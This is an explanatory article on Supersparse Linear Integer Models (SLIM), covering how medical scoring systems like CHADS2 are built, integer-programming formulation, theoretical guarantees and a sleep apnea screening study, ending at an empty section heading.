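# Supersparse Linear Integer Models (SLIM): Learning Medical Scoring Systems by Integer Programming

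## What a medical scoring system is and how one is usually made

The Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM) is a machine learning method for building medical scoring systems from patient data. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published it in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2016. A scoring system is a short list of findings, each worth a few whole-number points. The user adds up the points and predicts "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Such scores let doctors make quick predictions without a computer, but good ones are hard to get from data because they have to be accurate and short, use small whole numbers, and often meet a strict limit set by users, such as a cap on false alarms. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) observed that doctors had made their scores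 either by agreeing on the points in a panel or by rounding the output of an ordinary statistical model. They proposed searching directly for the best whole-number points.

### Adding up a score

CHADS2 is a small and widely used example. It estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A patient gets 1 point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke"). A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and a past stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. Gage and colleagues, who introduced the score in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001), reported how often patients with each total went on to have a stroke when they took no drugs against clotting:

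| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes per 100 patient-years | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 |

Each extra point multiplies the stroke rate by about 1.5. The rates for the highest totals are uncertain because the study recorded only 94 strokes. For a total of 6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.5 to 27.4.

With this table, CHADS2 is a risk score, meaning a scoring system whose totals also translate into probabilities. Without it, a clinic could still use the points to make a yes-or-no decision, such as flagging everyone with 2 or more. The clinic would then flag a patient if −1 + C + H + A + D + 2S > 0, where each letter is 1 if the patient has the finding and 0 if not. This rule is a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with zero. The weights are the points, and the constant −1, called the intercept, sets the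 threshold.

### Where the points come from

The designers of CHADS2 combined two existing schemes for sorting patients by stroke risk and assigned the points by hand, without a regression. DMU's *CHADS2 for Assessing Stroke Risk* attributes the score to expert opinion and adds that it was meant to be easy to memorize. The score was then tested on data from 1,733 Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for the anticlotting drug warfarin. Its c statistic, a measure of how well a score ranks patients, was 0.82, against 0.68 and 0.74 for the two older schemes. A panel can therefore produce a good score, but it can't tell whether a different set of points, equally easy to remember, would have been better.

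The other common way to make a score is to round the coefficients of a regression. SAPS II, which scores the risk of dying in hospital after admission to intensive care, was made this way. According to *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993), the data covered 13,152 patients in 137 intensive care units across 12 countries, and the score uses 17 variables. Le Gall and colleagues divided measurements such as age into ranges, estimated a logistic regression coefficient for each range, multiplied it by 10 and rounded to the nearest whole number. Multiplying by 10 preserves one decimal place of each coefficient, so rounding changes the score little, but it also makes the points large. Being 80 or older, for example, adds 18 points. Seventeen such numbers are hard to add in one's head, so a score meant for the bedside needs fewer variables and coarser points, and the coarser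 rounding makes it less accurate.

### How to judge a score

Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 have a disease, and a score flags 15 of them along with 16 of the 80 healthy people. The score has then missed 5 sick people and raised 16 false alarms. The 0–1 loss is the share of people the score misclassifies, here 21%. It gets its name from counting each wrong prediction as 1 and each right one as 0. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of sick people the score flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people it flags, here 16 of 80, or 20%.

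Doctors need both rates because a useless model can have a low 0–1 loss. Ustun and Rudin give the example of a model that never predicts a heart attack. If 1% of patients have one, the model is 99% accurate but has a TPR of zero.

TPR and FPR describe a score at one threshold, and lowering the threshold never reduces either. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking. The c statistic of CHADS2 is the same kind of measure, and SAPS II had an AUC of 0.86 on the 35% of patients its developers set aside for validation.

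Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the event. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, measure calibration by taking the gap between predicted and observed risk at each total score and averaging the gaps over all patients. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good AUC, or the reverse. Doubling every total doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUC stays the same, but the probabilities computed from the totals become far too extreme. A model that assigns every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUC of 0.5.

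A model's size is the number of features with non-zero points, also called the ℓ0 norm of its coefficients. CHADS2 has size 5. A small model is called sparse.

All of these numbers look better on the data used to build the model than on new patients. Researchers usually address this with cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the data into five parts, build the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. They then average the five results to estimate how the model would perform on new patients. This estimate is reliable only if they also choose the model's settings using just the training parts. If they instead try a thousand settings and report the best cross-validated result, that result will be partly due to luck.

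### Regression, surrogate losses and the lasso

Most data-driven scores begin as a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the products to get a total s. The coefficients can be any real numbers. The model then converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is above one half when s is above zero.

Logistic regression minimizes a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the 0–1 loss, because the number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly. The 0–1 loss moves in jumps. A small change to a coefficient usually changes no prediction, so an algorithm has no slope to follow downhill. The logistic loss for each patient is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the patient's total, with its sign reversed if the patient does not have the condition. A sick patient with a total of −10 adds 1 to the 0–1 loss, like any other mistake, but about 10 to the logistic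 loss, so a few odd cases can pull the coefficients toward values that fit them better. Using a surrogate also makes hard limits difficult to impose. To guarantee an FPR of at most 20%, an algorithm has to compute the FPR while it is fitting the model, and minimizing a surrogate loss does not involve computing it.

The lasso plays a similar role for sparsity. The number of non-zero coefficients also changes in jumps, so the lasso penalizes their total absolute size instead. This penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, which shortens the list of features, but it also shrinks the others. Ustun and Rudin point out that the lasso is guaranteed to find the right short list only under conditions that real data rarely meet.

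### Three ways to round

This process produces a regression model with a few coefficients, such as 1.4 or −2.6, which someone then has to convert into points. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin describe three common ways to do this, shown here with points between −5 and 5.

- Nearest integer: replace any coefficient beyond ±5 with ±5, then round each coefficient, and the intercept, to the closest whole number. Anything smaller than 0.5 in absolute value becomes zero and drops out of the score.
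- Rescale, then round: find the largest coefficient in absolute value, multiply all of them by whatever factor turns that one into 5, and then round. Small coefficients have a better chance of surviving.
- Unit weights: give every feature +1 or −1 according to the sign of its coefficient and ignore the size.

The last recipe goes back to a parole study that Burgess published in 1928, and several studies have found that unit weights predict surprisingly well. Antman and colleagues used it in 2000 for the TIMI score, which estimates the risk of death and further cardiac events. They screened 12 patient characteristics one at a time, kept those with a p-value under 0.20, ran a stepwise regression that retained those under 0.05, and then counted how many of the remaining characteristics a patient had. The rescaling factor is often a matter of taste. The developers of EDACS, a chest pain score,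 multiplied by eight because it was the smallest factor that gave them a sensible-looking set of whole numbers.

A made-up regression with four yes-or-no features shows what can happen. It predicts "yes" when

1.4 A + 1.4 B − 2.6 C + 0.4 D > 0.

Nearest-integer rounding gives the points 1, 1, −3 and 0. Rescaling multiplies everything by 5/2.6, or about 1.92, which yields 2.69, 2.69, −5 and 0.77, and so the points 3, 3, −5 and 1. Unit weights are 1, 1, −1 and 1. There are 16 possible patients, and these are the ones for whom some recipe changes the prediction:

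| Findings present | Regression | Nearest integer | Rescaled | Unit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +0.4, yes | 0, **no** | +1, yes | +1, yes |
| A, C, D | −0.8, no | −2, no | −1, no | +1, **yes** |
| B, C, D | −0.8, no | −2, no | −1, no | +1, **yes** |
| A, B, C | +0.2, yes | −1, **no** | +1, yes | +1, yes |
| A, B, C, D | +0.6, yes | −1, **no** | +2, yes | +2, yes |

Rounding changes each coefficient separately, but a prediction depends on their sum. For the patient with A, B and C, rounding lowered all three coefficients by 0.4, so the score fell by 1.2, from +0.2 to −1.

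Rescaling preserves all 16 predictions in this example but changes the probabilities. The regression gives the patient with A, B and C a probability of 55%, while the new total of +1 gives 73% in the same formula. Rescaling is not safe in general, because the result depends on the factor. Multiplying the original coefficients by 1.3 and rounding gives points of 2, 2, −3 and 1, which also preserve every prediction and are easier to add. Multiplying by 1.2 and rounding removes D from the score. None of the three methods compares candidate sets of points or checks any predictions before choosing its points.

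### Rounding in 2026

Researchers still make scores by rounding, and two such scores appeared on July 3, 2026. In *Development and Validation of a Predictive Model for Wheezing Illness*, De, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 330 children with a respiratory virus. They used the lasso to cut 25 candidate variables to 15 and a further regression to cut those to three, then rounded proportional points to the nearest integer.

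The paper on the other score gives enough detail to check it. In *Development of a risk score for intramyocardial hemorrhage in elderly STEMI patients*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) developed a score to predict bleeding into the heart muscle after doctors reopen a blocked artery in people aged 60 or over who have had a severe heart attack. They used data from 232 patients at one Chinese hospital, 77 of whom had the bleeding. Their stated rule is to assign 1 point to what they call the smallest coefficient, 0.70, then divide the other coefficients by 0.70 and round.

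| Finding | Coefficient | Divided by 0.70 | Nearest integer | Published points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renal insufficiency | 1.08 | 1.54 | 2 | 2 |
| Blockage in the left anterior descending artery | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Over 45 minutes from arrival to reopened artery | 0.94 | 1.34 | 1 | 2 |
| Disease in three coronary vessels | 1.81 | 2.59 | 3 | 3 |
| BNP (a blood marker of heart strain) over 100 pg/mL | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
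| Ejection fraction (share of blood pumped per beat) under 50% | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0 | 1 |

Half the entries don't match ordinary rounding. For example, a delay of over 45 minutes has a ratio of 1.34 but receives 2 points. The last two coefficients are smaller than the supposed smallest one, but each receives 1 point. Perhaps every ratio was rounded up and the minus sign ignored, which would reproduce the whole column, but the paper doesn't mention this.

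The last two rows have a deeper problem. Their coefficients describe the effect of 100 extra units of BNP and of one extra percentage point of ejection fraction, but the score gives a point for being past a cutoff. A point for each may well be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the regression. The formula that Wang and colleagues give for converting findings into a probability has the same mismatch. It multiplies "ejection fraction under 50%" by −0.062, so a weak heart slightly lowers the predicted risk while adding a point to the score.

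Their checks were unlikely to catch any of this. They multiplied all the coefficients by 0.91 to correct for overfitting and took the unchanged points as a sign of robustness, but the points depend on ratios between coefficients, which stay the same when every coefficient is multiplied by the same number. The AUC was 0.82, against 0.83 for a regression that kept BNP and ejection fraction as continuous measurements, so the ranking of patients was barely worse. Individual patients can still be put in the wrong risk group. Someone with a blocked left anterior descending artery, a long delay and raised BNP has 4 published points and counts as intermediate risk, a group in which 38.2% had the bleeding. If the delay's points were rounded to the nearest integer, which is 1, the same patient would have 3 points and count as low risk, a group in which 12.5% had the bleeding.

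## How SLIM builds a score by integer programming

SLIM treats the points as the unknowns in an optimization problem. The user prepares the features, lists the points that each may carry, sets a penalty for including each feature in the score, and adds any requirements the score must meet. A general-purpose optimization program, called a solver, then looks for the allowed score with the lowest objective value and reports how much better the best possible score could be. Because the constraints are linear and the points must be whole numbers, the problem is an integer program.

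The short preprint *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) introduced SLIM, setting out its objective and a first integer program. A longer preprint followed the same year. Its revised version, *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2014), explains many of the design choices. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) introduced most of what the journal paper adds to these preprints, including a guarantee on training accuracy and a way to shrink the data.

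### Preparing features and choosing the allowed points

A measurement such as age becomes a yes-or-no feature through a cutoff, such as "60 or over". A category such as blood type becomes one feature per value. Basic SLIM doesn't generate cutoffs, so the user takes them from medical practice or offers several for the solver to select from. For N patients, at most N − 1 cutoffs per measurement are useful, because two cutoffs between the same neighboring values split the patients identically. Ustun and Rudin also describe an extension that penalizes features and extra cutoffs separately and requires all the cutoffs of one measurement to move the score in the same direction.

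Points can usually be any whole number from −10 to 10, and the intercept has a wider range, such as −100 to 100. The allowed values can also have gaps. For a breast cancer score, Ustun and colleagues allowed only 0, ±1, ±5, ±10, ±50, ±100 and ±500. Users can also penalize awkward points instead of banning them. In one example from Ustun and Rudin, a feature must improve training accuracy by at least 1% to receive between 1 and 10 points, positive or negative, and by at least 5% to receive more.

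### The objective

SLIM minimizes

(1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ(λ · xᵢ) ≤ 0] + C0‖λ‖₀ + ε‖λ‖₁.

Here λ is the list of points, including the intercept, and xᵢ is the list of patient i's findings, with a 1 in front for the intercept. Their product λ · xᵢ is the patient's total. The label yᵢ is +1 if the patient has the condition and −1 if not, so yᵢ(λ · xᵢ) is positive when the total has the correct sign. The first term is therefore the 0–1 loss. The second term adds a penalty of C0 for each feature with non-zero points, and the third adds a tiny penalty for the absolute size of the points. Neither penalty applies to the intercept.

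Suppose there are 100 patients and two candidate scores. Ignoring the third term, their costs are:

| Score | C0 = 0.02 | C0 = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Three features, 10 errors | 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 | 0.10 + 0.015 = **0.115** |
| Two features, 11 errors | 0.11 + 0.04 = **0.15** | 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12 |

The trade-off parameter C0 is the most training accuracy that SLIM will give up to remove one feature, so a user can set it before seeing any results. With 100 training examples, each error lowers accuracy by 0.01. If removing a feature adds one error, SLIM removes it when C0 is above 0.01 (e.g. 0.02) and keeps it when C0 is below 0.01 (e.g. 0.005). The lasso's penalty can't be read as a number of errors per feature.

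Only part of the range of C0 matters. With P candidate features, a C0 below 1/(NP) makes the total penalty for using all of them smaller than the penalty for one error, so SLIM returns a score with the fewest training errors possible with the allowed points. Ustun and Rudin give 1 − 1/N as the upper limit, above which the score is certain to have no features. In practice the limit is lower, because a score with no features can still predict the more common class for everyone. Once C0 exceeds the share of patients in the rarer class, the penalty for adding any feature is larger than the reduction in error it could bring.

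The third term breaks ties between rules that make the same predictions with the same features. For example, it penalizes A + B > 0 less than 2A + 2B > 0. Ustun and Rudin divide the smaller of 1/N and C0 by the largest possible sum of absolute points, and set ε below the result. With 100 patients, C0 = 0.02 and five features worth up to 10 points each, ε must be below 0.01/50 = 0.0002, which keeps the term smaller than the penalty for one error.

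The paper's rule isn't always strict enough. If C0 is 0.009, removing a feature and making one extra error raises the objective by only 0.001, and a decrease in the third term can outweigh that. A smaller ε solves the problem.

### The integer program

Solvers need linear expressions, and neither "this patient is an error" nor "this feature is in the score" is linear in the points. SLIM therefore adds a variable for each such fact and uses constraints to tie it to the points. The program minimizes (1/N) Σψᵢ + ΣΦⱼ subject to:

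| Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|
| Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(λ₀ + λ₁xᵢ₁ + … + λ_P xᵢ_P) for each patient i | ψᵢ must be 1 if the score gets patient i wrong |
| −Λⱼαⱼ ≤ λⱼ ≤ Λⱼαⱼ for each feature j | αⱼ must be 1 if feature j has points; Λⱼ is the most points it may have |
| −βⱼ ≤ λⱼ ≤ βⱼ for each feature j | βⱼ is at least the absolute size of the points |
| Φⱼ = C0αⱼ + εβⱼ for each feature j | Φⱼ is the price of feature j |
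| λⱼ is an allowed value; ψᵢ and αⱼ are 0 or 1; βⱼ and Φⱼ are at least 0 | |

The first row is a "Big-M" constraint, named after the large constant M that switches it on and off. For example, suppose a patient has the disease and has findings A and B but not C. The candidate score is 2A + B + 4C − 4, so this patient's total is −1, which wrongly predicts no disease. With γ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. If ψ were 0, the constraint would be 0 ≥ 1.5, which is false, so ψ has to be 1 and the patient counts as an error. If the total were +2 instead, the right-hand side would be −1.5. Both values of ψ would then satisfy the constraint, and the solver would choose 0 because it gives a lower objective value.

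M has to be large enough that ψ = 1 always satisfies the constraint. If the intercept and the points all lie between −10 and 10, the lowest total this patient could have is −30, so M = 30.5 is enough. A needlessly large M would slow the solver down. Solvers start with an easier problem, the linear relaxation, in which the 0-or-1 variables can take fractions. There, the error above requires only ψ ≥ 1.5/30.5, or about 0.05. With M = 1,000 it would require only 0.0015, so the relaxation would barely penalize the mistake. When coefficients are unlimited, a "sufficiently large" M has to be guessed, but SLIM's points are bounded, so M can be calculated for each patient. The first preprint used a single M, the largest allowed point value times the largest feature value. That can be too small, since a total adds up several features, and an M that is too small rules out legitimate scores.

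The constant γ is the threshold that separates correct classifications from errors. With yes-or-no features and whole-number points, every total is a whole number, so any γ between 0 and 1 works. For other features, Ustun and Rudin use 0.1, so a correct total between 0 and 0.1 counts as an error.

SLIM counts a total of zero as an error for either class, because the right-hand side is then γ, which is positive. The CHADS2 rule −1 + C + H + A + D + 2S > 0 gives zero to everyone with one point, so SLIM would need −3 + 2C + 2H + 2A + 2D + 4S to express the same rule without ties. This version gives −1 to people with one original point and +1 to people with two. Ustun and Rudin's scores for sleep apnea and poisonous mushrooms have only even points, apparently for this reason. A user could halve the points and adjust the threshold without changing any prediction.

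### Adding the users' requirements

The variables that measure errors and features can also express operational constraints, the hard requirements that users set. Most take one line:

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| At most five features | α₁ + … + α_P ≤ 5 |
| False positive rate of at most 20% | sum of ψᵢ over healthy patients ≤ 0.20 × number of healthy patients |
| Hypertension can't lower the score | λ_hypertension ≥ 0 |
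| Not both "male" and "female" | α_male + α_female ≤ 1 |
| Heart attack and hypertension only if stroke is also in the score | α_heart attack + α_hypertension ≤ 2α_stroke |

In the last row, the right-hand side is 0 if stroke is left out, which excludes the other two, and 2 if it is included, which allows both. Sign constraints also shrink the set of scores that the solver has to search.

Users who limit false positives usually change the objective too. Suppose the data contain 20 sick people and 80 healthy ones, and the user limits the FPR to 20%. The user gives each missed sick person a weight W⁺ and each false alarm a weight W⁻, where the weights sum to 1. If W⁺ is above 80/81, one missed case counts more than 80 false alarms. This weighting alone would push SLIM toward flagging everybody, but the constraint allows at most 16 false alarms. If C0 is small enough, a single run of SLIM finds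 the score with the highest TPR within that limit. With a surrogate loss, the user would have to refit the model under many different weights and hope that one of them met the limit.

The inequality inside the constraint is backwards in Ustun and Rudin's formula, so the printed constraint limits the share of healthy people whom the score classifies correctly.

Users can express softer preferences by adjusting the penalty for each feature. If one test is more expensive or unpleasant than another, the user can raise its penalty from C0 to C0 + 0.02, and SLIM will then choose it over the other test only if doing so raises training accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. For a feature with missing values, the user fills them in by some standard method and raises the penalty by the share of patients who lacked a value. With 100 patients, C0 = 0.02 and five missing values, the penalty is 0.07,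 so SLIM includes the feature only if it prevents more than seven errors. In effect, this treats every filled-in value as an error. It doesn't correct the bias that arises when, for example, doctors order a test only for patients they are already worried about.

### Solving the program and reading the optimality gap

The solver uses branch and bound. The relaxation's minimum objective value is a lower bound for the original problem, because every score allowed in the original problem is also allowed in the relaxation. The solver then splits the problem, for instance into scores that give hypertension at most 2 points and scores that give it at least 3, and solves the relaxation of each branch. It can discard a branch whose lower bound is higher than the objective value of a score it has already found.

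At any moment, the solver has a best score so far and a lower bound on the objective value of any allowed score. Suppose there are 100 patients, the best score has an objective value of 0.150, and the bound is 0.135. The optimality gap is 0.015, which solvers usually report as a percentage of the best score's objective value, here 10%. No score with the same number of features can make two fewer errors, because its objective value would be about 0.130, which is below the bound. A gap of zero proves that no allowed score has a lower objective value on the training data. If time runs out before the gap closes, the best score found still meets every constraint and may well be optimal. Ustun and colleagues found that in many cases the solver reached the best score early and spent the remaining time proving it was optimal. They suggest starting the solver from a rounded regression so that it has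 a reasonable score from the outset.

Proving that a score is optimal can take a long time because the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP. Trying every score is impractical. With 33 candidate features, at most five in the score, points from −10 to 10 and an intercept from −100 to 100, there are about 1.54 × 10¹⁴ possible scores, and a computer that checked a million per second would need almost five years. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular datasets can be much easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite studies reporting that better algorithms and hardware have made integer-programming solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

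Ustun and Rudin also propose a way to remove patients from the data before the main search, by solving N + 1 relaxed problems that are much easier than the original. The first gives a predicted class for each patient and a lower bound on the objective value, say 0.08. Any known score gives an upper bound, say 0.15. Each of the other N problems forces one patient into the class opposite to the one first predicted. If the lower bound then rises to 0.17, no optimal score can put that patient in that class, so the patient can be removed. On data about 250 firms, some of which went bankrupt, this removed over 40% of the examples when the known score was the trivial one with no points, and over 80% with a better one. The remaining problem is smaller but of the same kind, so it is still NP-hard.

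The paper's proof that the smaller dataset has the same optimal scores overlooks a case. Suppose a dataset has 100 sick people with a blood reading of 30, 100 healthy people with a reading of 10, one healthy person with 21 and one sick person with 19. The best rules, such as "sick if above 25", make one error. The procedure can remove the 200 clear cases, since every good rule agrees on them. The rule "sick if below 20" is then perfect for the two people left, but wrong about all 200 who were removed. To be safe, the user has to keep the settled predictions as constraints. This still saves the solver work, because it no longer has to decide those patients' error variables.

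Ustun and Rudin's *slim-matlab* sets up these integer programs in MATLAB, and *slim-python* (2016), on Ustun's GitHub account ustunb, sets them up in Python. Both let users set hard limits on model size and error rates, and both need CPLEX, a commercial IBM solver that is free for students and faculty at accredited institutions. The Python package was written for Python 2.7, which is no longer supported. Ustun also submitted SLIM problems to MIPLIB 2017, a public collection that developers use to test their solvers.

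### What the theory guarantees

Restricting the points to whole numbers could cost accuracy. The first theorem in Ustun and Rudin's paper gives a range of points that is wide enough to rule this out on the training data. Take any linear classifier with real-valued coefficients. A patient's margin is the absolute value of their total divided by the length of the coefficient vector (the square root of the sum of squared coefficients). If whole-number points may run from −Λ to Λ, some choice of them makes no more training errors than the original classifier whenever

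Λ > X√P / (2γ_min),

where P is the number of features, X is the length of the longest patient vector and γ_min is the smallest margin. The proof rounds. It scales the coefficient vector to length 1 and moves each coefficient to the nearest multiple of 1/Λ, a shift of at most 1/(2Λ). Together these shifts change a patient's total by at most X√P/(2Λ). If that is less than the smallest margin, no total changes sign.

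With five yes-or-no features, a patient who has all five findings has a vector of length √5. If the smallest margin is 0.1, Λ has to exceed √5 × √5/0.2 = 25, so the theorem does not cover the usual range of −10 to 10. The theorem is conservative because it allows for the worst possible rounding. In the four-feature regression from the previous section, the smallest margin is about 0.06, excluding the patient with no findings, whose total is always zero. The formula then requires points up to 33, although 3, 3, −5 and 1 reproduce every prediction. A corollary relaxes the requirement by ignoring the k − 1 patients with the smallest margins, but allows up to k − 1 extra errors. Neither result covers a limit on the number of features, which can reduce accuracy however large the points are.

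A separate bound deals with new patients. Since the allowed scores are finite in number, it's possible to bound how far any of them could look better in training than it really is. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score in a set of K satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)),

provided that the training data are a random sample of the population in which doctors will use the score. For 1,922 patients, the size of the sleep apnea dataset, and the 1.54 × 10¹⁴ scores counted above, the gap at 95% confidence is at most 0.096. If the score could use all 33 features, it would be 0.168. Short scores with small points thus come with a better guarantee, although a more restricted set may also contain no score with a low training error. Ustun and Rudin tighten the bound further by leaving out scores that SLIM would never return, such as those with more than 1/C0 features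 or with points that share a common factor.

The 0.096 gap applies to the overall error rate. An FPR depends only on the people without the condition, and the sleep apnea data contain about 444 of them. With N = 444, the same formula gives a gap of 0.20. A score that meets a 20% FPR limit in training is therefore only guaranteed to stay below about 40% on new patients, and its actual FPR has to be estimated by testing.

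## Accuracy and sparsity in the sleep apnea study and the benchmark tests

Ustun and Rudin tried SLIM with doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital Sleep Laboratory who wanted a short score to screen for obstructive sleep apnea, a condition in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. The data covered 1,922 patients who had spent a night in the laboratory while instruments recorded their breathing, brain activity and blood oxygen. Of them, 76.9% had apnea. The records contained 33 yes-or-no features, such as snoring, smoking and high blood pressure.

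The doctors made three demands:

- The FPR had to be at most 20%, with the TPR as high as possible within that limit.
- The score could use at most five features.
- The points had to make medical sense. High blood pressure, for example, could not lower a patient's score.

SLIM included all three as constraints in a single integer program. Ustun and Rudin allowed points from −10 to 10 and gave the solver one hour per model.

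### The five-line score

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index (BMI) of 30 or over | 2 |
| BMI of 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

The score predicts apnea if the total is above 1. A 52-year-old man with a BMI of 33 and normal blood pressure has 2 points, and a 64-year-old woman with hypertension and a BMI of 27 has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so the score predicts apnea for both.

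Ustun and Rudin also describe the score in words, but their description leaves this woman out. It flags a woman only if she has a BMI of 40 or over and is also hypertensive or at least 60 years old. Under the points, any woman with at least two of those three findings is flagged. The verbal rule is correct for men, who need only one finding and for whom a BMI of 30 is high enough to count. A clinic that used the verbal rule instead of the points would miss every woman aged 60 or over with hypertension and a BMI below 40.

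### Results under the hospital's demands

Ustun and Rudin compared SLIM with eight other methods using ten-fold cross-validation. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them but rarely makes any zero. The elastic net combines this penalty with the lasso's. A support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with the widest-margin boundary, and its RBF version allows curved boundaries. CART and C5.0 build decision trees, and C5.0 can also produce lists of rules.

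| Method | Test TPR | Test FPR | Features, leaves or rules | Demands met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 61.4% | 20.9% | 5 | all |
| Elastic net | 44.2% | 18.8% | 3 | all |
| Lasso | 29.3% | 8.6% | 3 | all |
| Ridge | 66.0% | 20.6% | 30 | FPR only |
| SVM, RBF | 64.3% | 20.8% | 33 | FPR only |
| SVM, linear | 62.7% | 19.8% | 31 | FPR only |
| C5.0 rules | 84.0% | 43.0% | 26 | none |
| C5.0 tree | 81.3% | 42.9% | 39 | none |
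| CART | 93.0% | 70.4% | 8 | none |

SLIM's TPR was 4.6 percentage points lower than ridge's at almost the same FPR, but SLIM used 25 fewer features. Ustun and Rudin trained the other methods under many settings and discarded the models that failed the requirements. Only 4.8% of the lasso's 39,000 settings met all three requirements, as did 1.0% of the elastic net's. No setting of the tree and rule methods even met the FPR limit.

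The gap between 61.4% and 29.3% overstates SLIM's advantage over the lasso, because the lasso model also raised far fewer false alarms. The lasso model adds 0.13 for snoring and 0.12 for hypertension, subtracts 0.26 for being female, subtracts 0.17 for every patient, and flags those whose total is positive. It therefore flags only men who both snore and have hypertension. A rule with three yes-or-no features can produce only a few different FPRs, so it may be impossible to get close to 20% without going over. The elastic net model flags roughly the men who snore. Neither model can flag a woman, although women made up about 35% of the patients with apnea.

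Two further comparisons are fairer. In the first, Ustun and Rudin kept the FPR limit and the sign constraints but let the other models use more features. The lasso and the elastic net needed at least eight features to match SLIM's TPR. In the second, they kept the limit on features and the sign constraints but varied the FPR from 5% to 95%, training 19 more SLIM models. SLIM had a higher TPR than the other models across the whole range.

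The 20% limit applied to the training data, where SLIM's FPR averaged 19.7%. On the test folds it averaged 20.9% and ranged from 15.0% to 30.4%. Each fold contained only about 44 people without apnea, so one extra false alarm raised the FPR by more than 2 points. Chance alone could produce a range this wide. The average is much more reliable, and it's far below the roughly 40% that the theoretical guarantee allowed. A clinic that needs the true rate to stay under 20% should still set a stricter limit in training, such as 17%.

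For the other methods, Ustun and Rudin accepted any setting with an average test FPR of up to 20.9%, the same as SLIM's. The elastic net model that they count as meeting the limit had an FPR of 20.7% when they trained it on all the data. They also used test results to choose settings for these methods, which they acknowledge may have made SLIM's competitors look better than they are.

Meeting the FPR limit meant missing about 570 of the 1,478 people with apnea. The score classified about 65% of the patients correctly, whereas flagging everybody would have been right for 76.9%. About 62% of the patients it did not flag had apnea, so a low score could not rule out the condition in this clinic.

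### Medical history or symptoms?

Doctors usually suspect apnea because of symptoms such as snoring and tiredness. Ustun, Westover, Rudin and Bianchi (2016), in *Clinical Prediction Models for Sleep Apnea*, used the same patients to test whether medical history predicts apnea better. If it does, a hospital could screen people automatically from their records. The researchers trained SLIM on 17 features that a medical record could supply, on 14 symptoms, and on everything together. They allowed each model up to ten features, with points from −20 to 20, and repeated the training under 19 different FPR limits to trace a curve.

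| Features offered | SLIM AUC | Ridge AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.785 | 0.804 |
| Medical history | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| Symptoms | 0.670 | 0.692 |

With either method, leaving out the symptoms reduced accuracy only slightly, while using the symptoms alone reduced it a lot. The five-line score also uses no symptoms, even though they were available to SLIM.

In the paper's tests, a ten-feature SLIM score had a TPR of 64.2% and an FPR of 23.0%, compared with 61.6% and 20.8% for the five-feature score. Both rates rose by about the same amount, so the extra features brought little or no improvement. They also made the arithmetic harder, since the longer score has points as large as 16 and a threshold of 29.

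At this size, the lasso was just as good. A nine-feature lasso model that satisfied the sign constraints had a TPR of 63.7% and an FPR of 22.3%. Its coefficients are decimals such as 0.81 and −0.96. Westover and colleagues object that rounding them would change the model's accuracy, but they did not round them to measure the effect. Rudin and Ustun likewise report in *Optimized Scoring Systems* that most methods performed about equally well on these data when the models were unconstrained. SLIM's advantage was in the very short scores that the doctors had asked for.

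Westover and colleagues compare their ten-feature score with STOP-BANG, an eight-item questionnaire that many clinics use. In its original validation on surgical patients, STOP-BANG had a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 43.6%, so it finds more cases than the SLIM score but also produces more false positives. In a population where 10% of people have apnea, a positive result would raise a person's probability of having it to 23% with the SLIM score and 17% with STOP-BANG. A negative result would lower it to 5% with the SLIM score and 3% with STOP-BANG. These figures come from different groups of patients, so determining which tool is better would require testing both on the same people.

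All the SLIM results come from one specialist laboratory, and doctors had referred most of its patients because they suspected apnea. The "medical record" features came from a questionnaire that patients filled in before their night in the laboratory. Rudin and Ustun estimate that automated screening across the United States would cost about $1.6 billion in extra sleep tests and save $5.9 billion in car accidents within a year. The estimate assumes that these patients resemble everyone at risk in the country, which is doubtful because most of them had been referred.

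### Eight public datasets

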